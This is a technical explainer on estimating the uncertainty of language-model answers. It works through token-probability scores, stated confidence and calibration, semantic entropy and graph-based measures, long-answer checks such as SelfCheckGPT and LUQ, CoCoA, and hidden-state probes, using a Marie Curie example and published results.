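### Scores from token probabilities

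Scores are simple to compute when token probabilities are available. Suppose someone asks where Marie Curie was born, and the model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", with each word as one token. The token probabilities are 0.60, 0.99, 0.95, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80. For the last token, the model also gives "Paris" a probability of 0.15 and "1867" a probability of 0.05. Sampling could therefore have produced the wrong answer, "Marie Curie was born in Paris", with the same probabilities except for 0.15 at the end.

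The sequence probability is the product of all six token probabilities, which is 0.44 for Warsaw and 0.08 for Paris. It falls with length because every factor is at most 1. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a 10-token answer scores 0.82 and a 100-token answer scores 0.13. Ranking by sequence probability therefore tends to place short answers above long ones, whether or not they are correct. The product is also the probability of one exact wording, so answers that make the same claim, such as "Warsaw", "In Warsaw" and "Warsaw, Poland", split the probability between them.

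Length normalisation takes the geometric mean instead:

p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T).

Perplexity is 1/p̄, so it contains the same information, with low values for confident answers. The Warsaw answer has a p̄ of 0.87 and a perplexity of 1.15, while the Paris answer has a p̄ of 0.66 and a perplexity of 1.52. Normalisation removes the automatic penalty for length, but easy tokens now dilute the one that determines whether the answer is correct. A long wrong answer can therefore score higher than a short one with the same mistake. The model gave Paris a probability of 15%, yet the whole sentence scores 0.66. If the answer had been just "Paris", it would have scored 0.15.

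Another option is to score the answer by its least likely token, so that likely tokens can't raise the score, however many there are. This works for Paris, which scores 0.15. Warsaw scores 0.60 because of the word "Marie", where the only uncertainty was whether to start the sentence with the name or with "She". Long answers contain many such choices of wording, so the minimum also tends to fall with length.

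Token entropy uses the alternatives as well as the token that the model wrote:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary. At the last position it is 0.88 bits, and it is the same whether the software picks Warsaw or Paris. Entropy at a position measures the spread of what the model might write next, so it cannot favour one continuation over another. Researchers usually average it over the answer or take the highest value.

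The limit of 20 candidates affects entropy more than the other scores. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.71 and the next nineteen 0.01 each, which leaves 0.10 for tokens that the API doesn't list. The entropy is about 2.3 bits if ten tokens share that 0.10, but 3.6 bits if it is spread evenly over a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.1's. The gap is small wherever the top few tokens have nearly all the probability, as they do at most positions.

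The limit also affects the other scores. When the model writes a token from outside the top 20, OpenAI reports its log probability as −9999.0. One such value in a 50-token answer brings the average log probability to about −200 and the normalised probability to zero. Anyone computing perplexity from the API has to replace that value first, for instance with the log probability of the twentieth candidate, which is the highest value the token could have had.

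### Weighting the tokens that carry meaning

Two methods from 2024 try to stop words like "Marie" and "was" from counting as much as "Warsaw". Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2024) proposed the first in *MARS*, short for meaning-aware response scoring. It replaces the equal exponents of the geometric mean with weights:

MARS = Πₜ pₜ^(wₜ), with wₜ = 1/(2T) + uₜ/2.

The importance scores uₜ add up to 1 and come from a small separate model, which estimates how much each phrase contributes to answering the question. Each token's weight is the average of an equal share and its importance score, so every token counts. If "Warsaw" or "Paris" has an importance of 0.9 and the other five words 0.02 each, the final word gets a weight of 0.53 and each of the others 0.09. The score for Warsaw falls from 0.87 to 0.84, and the score for Paris from 0.66 to 0.34.

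Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, looks at the alternatives instead. At each position the software puts the other likely words in place of the one the model wrote, and an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, compares the results. An alternative may keep the meaning, contradict it, or change the subject. The score leaves out alternatives that change the subject:

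CCPₜ = p(same meaning) / (p(same meaning) + p(contradiction)).

At the last position, "Paris" contradicts "Warsaw", while "1867" would make the sentence about when Curie was born, so the calculation leaves it out. Warsaw scores 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84 and Paris 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.16. At the first position, "She" means the same as "Marie Curie", so that position scores close to 1 despite the 0.60. A claim's score is the product of its words' scores. Fadeeva and colleagues designed the method to mark individual claims in long texts and tested it on model-written biographies.

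| Score | "… born in Warsaw" | "… born in Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity (lower is more confident) | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Least likely token | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Entropy at the last token | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| MARS | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Both methods add a helper model, and claim-conditioned probability runs its helper many times per answer. That method needs only a few top alternatives per position, so the limit of 20 does little harm. Neither method can catch an error that the model makes with high probability. If the model had given Paris a probability of 0.95, every score in the table would favour Paris except entropy, which is the same for both answers.

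### P(True)

Token probabilities can also measure a model's judgement of an answer that already exists. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), the probability of the token "True" when a model judges its own answer, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Some probability may go to other tokens, such as "Yes" or "The", so in practice it helps to rescale:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

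If "True" gets 0.54 and "False" 0.06, the score is 0.90.

Asking the model to judge its own answer avoids two faults of sequence probability, because the judgement concerns the answer's content rather than its wording and takes one token however long the answer is. It requires a second request, but this takes little compute because the model writes almost nothing. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judged their own answers better, and that models judged an answer better after seeing several others they had sampled for the same question.

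Customers can't compute P(True) from GPT-6 Astra. They could send Astra's answer to GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off and read the probability Terra assigns to "True". That would be a weaker model's assessment of a stronger model's answer, and it would need testing on labelled answers before anyone relied on it.

The name P(True) can also be confusing because papers use it for different signals. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses the symbol P_true for verbalized confidence, obtained by asking the model to assess the probability that its answer is correct, rather than for the probability of a token. Readers comparing P(True) results across papers should check which signal each paper used.

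### Stated confidence

Stated confidence needs only text output, so it works on every model in the first table. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100% that it is correct. The developer can request both in one reply, ask for the probability in a second message, or ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. The last option makes the model consider alternatives before it gives a probability.

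*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that most confidence values stated by earlier models lay between 80% and 100% and were usually multiples of five, much as people talk about confidence. The average stated confidence is therefore too high on any task where the model is right less than about 80% of the time. And with only four or five values in regular use, many correct and wrong answers get the same score, so there may be no threshold that withholds only the worst 10% of answers.

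Ordinary training gives a model little reason to state honest numbers. If developers reward it only for correct answers, writing "100%" costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. With q for the stated probability and y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.40 when it states 100% confidence and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it states 60%. They reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy. This kind of training requires control of the model's weights, as does the fine-tuning method by Kapoor and colleagues (2024), which Mbacke and colleagues describe as expensive. Customers of a closed model therefore have to use its stated confidence as the developer left it.

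Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on six datasets and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They traced the gain to behaviors such as trying another approach and backtracking. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models were still typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that longer reasoning made this worse. These results are partly compatible, since a reasoning model can be better calibrated than a non-reasoning one and still be overconfident. But they conflict on whether more reasoning helps. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and developers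 have published little that would resolve the question for newer models.

### Two opposite claims about calibration

Shorinwa and colleagues report that stated confidence is better calibrated than a model's raw token probabilities, but also that methods based on token probabilities are generally better calibrated than stated confidence. The experiments supporting these two claims used different kinds of models and tasks.

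*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) supports the use of stated confidence. The study used short factual questions to test ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models trained on human feedback to behave as assistants. The models' stated probabilities often had about half the ECE of their conditional probabilities. But the companies did not reveal token probabilities for these models, so the researchers estimated the conditional probabilities by sampling ten answers and counting how often each appeared. The study therefore compared stated confidence with something closer to a sampling-based method than to perplexity.

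Evidence for token probabilities comes largely from models that had not yet been trained on human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter whose probability is easy to read. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the ECE of GPT-4's token probabilities rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after training on human feedback. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies of tokens in text, which is close to rewarding calibration, whereas human feedback rewards answers that people prefer.

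Some of the evidence for token probabilities is about ranking. Xiong and colleagues found that white-box methods had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, 0.605 against 0.522, but neither is much better than chance.

Both claims can be true, because the first applies to assistants answering in free text and the second to pretrained models answering multiple-choice questions. Nearly all API users are in the first situation, but the finding matters little to those with labelled answers, because they can recalibrate either signal.

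### Phrases of doubt

Models also generate phrases that signal doubt, such as "I think" or "it is likely that", which readers may find more natural than percentages. A phrase may indicate a different level of confidence when a model uses it than when a person does. This would matter less if each model used its phrases consistently, because a developer could then work out what probability "perhaps" corresponds to for that model.

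Liu and Cohan (May 2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told each model to use at most one phrase of doubt per sentence. For every sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model judge whether each answer contradicted the sentence. They used the share of answers that did not contradict it as the model's confidence in that sentence. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences with a given phrase to get the phrase's value for each model and dataset. They kept only phrases that a model used at least ten times, and treated the absence of a phrase as its own marker.

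The values carried over well to new questions from the same dataset, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16 depending on the model. Applying values from one dataset to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset was 0.60 or higher, so the same phrase tended to stand for more agreement on easy datasets than on hard ones.

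Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across datasets, 0.12, partly because its phrases all stand for nearly the same confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their values was only 8% of the mean. This makes the values easy to predict, but it also means that the choice of phrase carries almost no information.

The order of the phrases appeared more stable, largely because of sentences without any phrase of doubt. With those sentences included, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan left them out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it remained at 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence contains a phrase of doubt is more informative than which phrase it contains.

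The study compares phrases such as "probably" with how often the model's sampled answers agree, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as fully confident. To find out how often sentences with "probably" are correct, a developer has to label some of them as right or wrong and count the right ones, separately for each kind of task.

### Combining stated confidence with past results

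A team that has labelled answers for testing a score can also use those answers to improve the score. Mbacke and colleagues did this in August 2026 with GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and the open model Llama 4 Maverick. They used between 4,326 and 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. CommonsenseQA and SciQ are multiple-choice tests, and Natural Questions and SimpleQA ask for short factual answers.

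They set aside some of the labelled questions as a reference set. For each new question, the software finds the 20 most similar questions in that set and looks up whether the model got them right. A simple classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest, then predicts whether the new answer is correct. Its inputs are those 20 results, the similarities, and any existing scores. One version used only stated confidence as the existing score and needed a single answer. The full version added three scores computed from 20 more sampled answers. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

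| Dataset | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, with similar questions | AUROC, with similar questions and samples | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 |

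The calibration of stated confidence depends heavily on the task, with an ECE ranging from 0.021 on SciQ to 0.325 on SimpleQA. The SciQ result is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4.1 must have answered roughly 97% of the questions correctly, and a model that habitually states 95% or more will be well calibrated at that accuracy. This accuracy can be inferred from the ECE of 0.966 for APRICOT, a competing classifier in the same test, which is possible only if APRICOT gave scores near zero to answers that were almost all correct.

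The last column shows how much a single fitted number can repair. Temperature scaling, in this use, turns the stated confidence c into its log-odds, divides by a constant τ and converts back:

c′ = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

With τ = 2, a stated 90% becomes 75%. Temperature scaling cut the ECE on Natural Questions from 0.322 to 0.016. It reduced the ECE much less on SimpleQA, probably because a stated confidence above 50% never drops below 50%, however large τ is. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct a model that states 90% and is right a third of the time. Platt scaling could, because it has a second constant that shifts the whole curve.

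Looking up similar questions improved ranking only slightly, raising the AUROC of stated confidence by an average of 0.015 across the twelve combinations of dataset and GPT-4.1 version. It was no better calibrated overall than temperature scaling, which had the lower ECE in seven of the twelve. The version with sampled answers raised AUROC by an average of 0.072. Mbacke and colleagues report the better of the two classifiers for each dataset, which slightly inflates the results of both versions but not enough to explain the difference between 0.015 and 0.072.

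Most of the gain came from the factual questions. On SimpleQA, the best of the three sampling scores, used alone, reached 0.769 for GPT-4.1, far above the 0.632 of stated confidence. Stated confidence did better on the multiple-choice tests, reaching 0.895 on SciQ compared with 0.653 for the best sampling score. OpenAI has scheduled the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown in October 2026 and the largest for January 2027. A team with a newer model would have to repeat the comparison on its own questions to find out whether the extra answers are worth paying for.

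## Comparing several sampled answers

Every method that compares sampled answers assumes that a model will give the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, and different answers if it is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib. Sometimes it answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call such an error a confabulation, meaning a wrong answer that depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026) links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over admissions of ignorance.

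Agreement among sampled answers can be a misleading sign of correctness in two ways. A model can repeat the same error, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception, and comparing the answers will not reveal it. A question can also have several right answers, so that correct answers differ and cause a false alarm. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

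### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Marie Curie was born, and no two answers have the same wording. Six say Warsaw, three say Paris and one says Vienna. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, the highest possible for ten answers, although most of them agree. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

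Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. An entailment model takes two answers, each with the question attached, and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The question is needed because "Warsaw" alone isn't a statement and can't imply anything. The model then repeats the check in the opposite direction, and two answers share a group only if each implies the other. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model by labelling 300 answers by hand, and it was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on the other.

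The software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so it doesn't have to check all 45 pairs that ten answers make. If the Warsaw answers come first and Vienna last, 12 comparisons are enough. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models don't guarantee this, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

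The last step is to take the entropy over the groups, which hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats.

It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.303 if all ten meant something different.

This calculation only counts answers, so it needs only their text. Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy. Their main version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total. If the length-normalised probability is 0.8 for each Warsaw answer and 0.4 for each of the other four, the groups add up to 4.8, 1.2 and 0.4. Dividing by 6.4 gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.703. Kuhn and colleagues had used a third formula, which averages −log p over the groups without dividing by the total. The values that papers report as "semantic entropy" may therefore be different quantities.

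Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well as using token probabilities. When a provider doesn't return these probabilities, counting is the only option.

Kuhn and colleagues got the best ranking at a temperature of 0.5, where the answers varied enough to reflect the model's uncertainty but were still fairly accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such choices. Their finding helps users of recent Claude models, which reject any temperature below 1.

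### The original results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about passages given to the model. Counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten answers formed an average of 3.89 groups when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

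On CoQA, the ten answers formed an average of 1.77 groups when the model was wrong, which gives a rough idea of how often errors repeat. Every question has at least one group, so all ten answers must have fallen into a single group for at least 23% of these questions. Discrete semantic entropy is zero for those questions, the same as for a fact the model knows perfectly. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct, because the study graded answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer.

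Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature* made semantic entropy widely known. They tested it with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

They also inferred that arbitrary errors are a principal category of mistakes, because the trained classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it can in principle catch both repeated and arbitrary errors. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have done badly only because it was simple and learned from just 400 examples per dataset. Both papers used models from 2022 and 2023, and the share of repeated errors may be different in current models.

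### Treating the answers as a graph

Lin and colleagues wanted a measure that needs only text and doesn't force answers into groups. They treat each answer as a point in a network and give every pair a similarity between 0 and 1. They tried three kinds of similarity:

- the number of words two answers share, divided by the number of different words in both;
- the probability that one answer entails the other, according to an entailment model;
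- 1 minus the probability that one answer contradicts the other.

Shared words are a poor guide to meaning. "Born in Warsaw" and "born in Paris" share two of their four distinct words, so they get a similarity score of 0.5 although they contradict each other. Measures based on contradiction have a different problem. One model, asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These don't contradict each other, so such a measure gives the model a fairly low uncertainty score. Entailment worked best, and the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the formula applied to it.

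The simplest formula, Deg, uses the degree of each answer, which is the sum of its similarities to all m answers, including itself:

Deg = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m².

In the Curie example, let similarity be 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Each Warsaw answer then has degree 6, each Paris answer 3 and the Vienna answer 1. The degrees add up to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, so Deg is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement mean different things. Leaving out each answer's similarity to itself would raise Deg to 0.64.

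Deg also gives each answer its own confidence, dⱼ/m, which is 0.6 for Warsaw, 0.3 for Paris and 0.1 for Vienna. Semantic entropy scores only the question.

EigV, the other main formula, extends counting groups to cases where the groups blur into one another. With W for the table of similarities and D for a table with the degrees on its diagonal, it uses the eigenvalues λ of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian:

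L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), EigV = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

When the groups are completely separate, L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group. In the example it has three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1, so EigV is 3. EigV therefore equals the number of meanings, regardless of how many answers share each one. If eight answers said Warsaw, one Paris and one Vienna, EigV would still be 3, but Deg would drop to 0.34 and semantic entropy to 0.639.

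In one test, Lin and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. The model's accuracy was 62% on all questions and around 90% on the half with the lowest Deg.

### When similarity is a matter of degree

Suppose the three Paris answers had been "Poland" instead. "Warsaw" implies "Poland", but "Poland" doesn't imply "Warsaw", so semantic entropy keeps them in separate groups and stays at 0.898, even though the model is clearly less uncertain than when its answers were split between Warsaw and Paris. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

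The graph measures handle this better. When entailment is used as the similarity, a Warsaw answer and a Poland answer score about 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. Deg then falls from 0.54 to 0.36 and EigV from 3 to 2.3.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, brought graded similarity into entropy itself. Their method turns the similarities into a matrix called a kernel, scales it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues:

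KLE = −Σₖ λₖ ln λₖ.

The simplest kernel for this example is the table of similarities divided by ten. When the answers are Warsaw, Paris and Vienna, its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so kernel language entropy equals semantic entropy, 0.898. Nikitin and colleagues proved that for any grouping, there is a kernel that makes the two equal, so semantic entropy is a special case of their method. Replacing Paris with Poland changes the eigenvalues to 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10 and lowers kernel language entropy to 0.789.

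They recommend a more elaborate kernel, the heat kernel e^(−tL), where L is D − W. It also counts indirect links, so two answers become more similar if both resemble a third. The user has to choose t, which controls how far similarity spreads. If t is too large, the entropy falls to nearly zero as soon as the answers have a few links. In tests on 60 combinations of model and dataset, the heat-kernel version outperformed semantic entropy in most cases. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. The method needs no token probabilities, although Liu and colleagues list kernel language entropy as white-box.

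Kernel language entropy still gives one value per question. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score a particular answer y* by how close it is to the other answers, giving more weight to the probable ones:

SD(y*) = Σᵢ pᵢ kᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ, with kᵢ = 1 − P(contradiction) − ½ P(neutral).

Here pᵢ is the length-normalised probability of sampled answer i, and kᵢ is the entailment model's score from comparing that answer with y*. The score is 1 if the two have the same meaning, ½ if they are unrelated and 0 if they contradict each other. If all ten answers are equally probable, Warsaw scores 0.60 when the answers in the second group are Paris. If they are Poland instead, kᵢ is about 0.75 for each of them, the average of 1 in one direction and ½ in the other, and Warsaw's score rises to 0.825.

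| Measure | Warsaw 6, Paris 3, Vienna 1 | Warsaw 6, Poland 3, Vienna 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Semantic entropy, counting answers | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Deg | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| EigV | 3 | 2.3 |
| Kernel language entropy, simplest kernel | 0.898 | 0.789 |
| Semantic density of "Warsaw" (higher is more confident) | 0.60 | 0.825 |

Because unrelated answers get half credit, ten answers that have nothing to do with one another each have a semantic density of 0.55, only just below the 0.60 for Warsaw when six answers out of ten agree. Lin and colleagues' plague example illustrates the risk of treating a lack of contradiction as a sign of confidence.

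Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, but the design of the test favoured it. Qiu and Miikkulainen scored every distinct answer among the ten they generated for each question. Semantic entropy gives one value per question, so it could not separate the right answers to a question from the wrong ones. Its AUROC in this test was between 0.545 and 0.690, well below the average of 0.790 in the *Nature* paper. The gap should be smaller when users see only one answer per question.

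Semantic density also needs token probabilities, and it generates its answers with diverse beam search, which requires control over how the model picks tokens. Qiu and Miikkulainen describe a version that replaces the probabilities with the frequency of each answer, but it takes many more samples.

### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person almost never imply each other in full, so grouping whole answers breaks down for long texts. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, score a long answer sentence by sentence instead. The software samples N further answers to the same question and checks each sentence rᵢ of the original against every sampled text Sₙ:

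score(rᵢ) = (1/N) Σₙ P(Sₙ contradicts rᵢ).

In another version, a language model answers yes or no to whether each sampled text supports the sentence. The version that needs the least compute uses no second model. It counts how often each word occurs in the samples and scores the sentence by its rarest word, since a name or date that appears only once in twenty texts is probably invented. *SelfCheck-Eval*, from June 2026, builds on this by pooling the counts of words with nearly the same meaning.

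Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people and other subjects. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The yes-or-no version scored 93.4 on the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the sentences with errors, compared with 92.5 for the contradiction version and 83.2 for GPT-3's average token probability. Guessing would score 73. Manakul and colleagues suggest the contradiction version as the most practical, because it does nearly as well as the yes-or-no version with much less computation.

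*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses similar comparisons to score the whole answer. It measures how well one sampled answer supports each sentence of another, averages over the sentences, and repeats this for every pair of answers. The uncertainty is 1 minus the overall average. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) groups LUQ with Deg as measures that summarise the links between answers without eigenvalues. But Deg compares whole texts, and Zhang and colleagues found that long answers then look alike whether or not their facts agree.

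They tested six models on biographies and measured the correlation between uncertainty and the share of correct facts, where −1 would be perfect. LUQ's correlations ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Deg's ranged from −0.04 to −0.64. LUQ beat SelfCheckGPT's contradiction version by only 0.01 to 0.07. Part of the correlation probably reflects fame, since the models wrote more accurate and more consistent biographies of well-known people.

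LUQ and SelfCheckGPT both have trouble with facts that the other sampled texts leave out. The entailment model gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, but both methods drop the third and rescale the other two to sum to 1. If a sampled biography doesn't mention a prize, the model might give 0.02 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.97 for neither. Rescaling raises the entailment probability to 0.67, so the biography appears to support the claim about the prize.

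Sentences can also mix true and false facts, so a variant called LUQ-ATOMIC uses ChatGPT to split each answer into single facts before checking them. It outperformed the original method. The *Nature* paper's method avoids the problem of omitted facts. For each claim in a biography, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The model that wrote the biography then answers each question three more times, and the software averages the semantic entropy over the questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method ranked the claims better than asking the model whether each one was likely to be true.

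Whether to score the whole text or its parts depends on what happens to a doubtful answer. A score for the whole text, such as LUQ's, is enough to decide whether to withhold a biography, but an editor who wants to remove the false parts needs a score for each sentence or claim.

### Combining agreement with token probability

By 2025, researchers had noticed that methods built on sampling sometimes did worse than the token probabilities of a single answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, give two reasons. The probabilities of answers with the same meaning can differ widely, which makes their sum unreliable. And averaging over all the samples measures uncertainty about the question, when the user needs to know about one answer. Their method starts from that answer and multiplies two quantities:

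CoCoA(y*) = u(y*) × (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − similarity(y*, yᵢ)).

The first factor, u, comes from token probabilities and can be −ln p(y*), perplexity or average token entropy. The second is the answer's average disagreement with the M samples. In the previous section's example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" had a probability of 0.44 and the Paris version 0.08, so −ln p is about 0.82 for Warsaw and 2.5 for Paris. If the samples are again six for Warsaw, three for Paris and one for Vienna, disagreement is 0.4 for Warsaw and 0.7 for Paris. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.33 for Warsaw and 1.75 for Paris, which makes Paris about five times as uncertain, compared with three times on token probability alone and less than twice on disagreement alone.

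Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on question answering, translation and summarisation with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a score identifies answers to withhold, with 0 for chance performance and 1 for perfect selection. Multiplying the token-probability score by disagreement improved it in 26 of 27 comparisons, but the gain over perplexity on question answering was only 0.02 to 0.04. For Llama 3.1 8B, CoCoA with perplexity scored 0.571, perplexity alone 0.532, Deg 0.422 and semantic entropy 0.397.

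These results may not carry over to the assistants most people use. All three models were only pretrained, and Nikitin and colleagues had found that methods using token probabilities did better on models not yet trained as assistants. The answer being evaluated was also the most probable of the samples, which may have helped scores that depend on probability.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) calls CoCoA "a strong upper bound" on what a score computed after generation can achieve, but warns that it may be too slow where delay matters. "Upper bound" is too strong a term, because nothing in the formula rules out a better method.

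Multiplication also causes a problem with reasoning models. In the arithmetic problem from the previous section, half the reasoning chains lead to 42 and half to 44, and the answer token has a probability of 0.99 after either chain. Disagreement is 0.5, but −ln 0.99 is only 0.01, so CoCoA gives an uncertainty score of 0.005. An answer with a probability of 0.7 that nine samples in ten agree with gets 0.036, which is about seven times higher even though more of the samples agree. A developer who applies CoCoA to a reasoning model needs to check that the token probability covers more than the final answer.

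The product also fails when the model repeats the same error. If all ten sampled answers are "Paris", disagreement is 0 and so is CoCoA, however low the token probability. Adding the two quantities would keep the signal from a low token probability, but Vashurin and colleagues found that multiplying them worked better across their tasks. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a very small Qwen model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong answer. The model's internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty, which comparing the answers' meanings could not have revealed.

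## Signals that need the model's internals

Comparing sampled answers cannot expose an error that a model makes every time. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can also use the numbers it computes while producing its answer as evidence.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a number to every entry in the list, and the resulting list is the model's hidden state, or internal state, after that layer. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The state after the last layer determines the logits for the next token. If the model's states tend to differ between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong, a small classifier called a probe can learn the difference from examples.

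### Training a probe to predict correctness

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained one of the simplest kinds of probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on tens of thousands of trivia questions and saved the hidden state at the last token of every question, before the model wrote anything. Then they let the model answer and labelled each answer by checking it against a reference. They averaged the states for the questions that the model got right, μ₊, and for those it got wrong, μ₋. The difference w = μ₊ − μ₋ is a direction that leads from wrong answers to right ones. A new question's score is how far its state h lies along that direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

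score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w, the difference between the averages, is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with the state (3.5, 2) is (1, 1) away from the midpoint, so it scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.4, which is on the side of the right answers.

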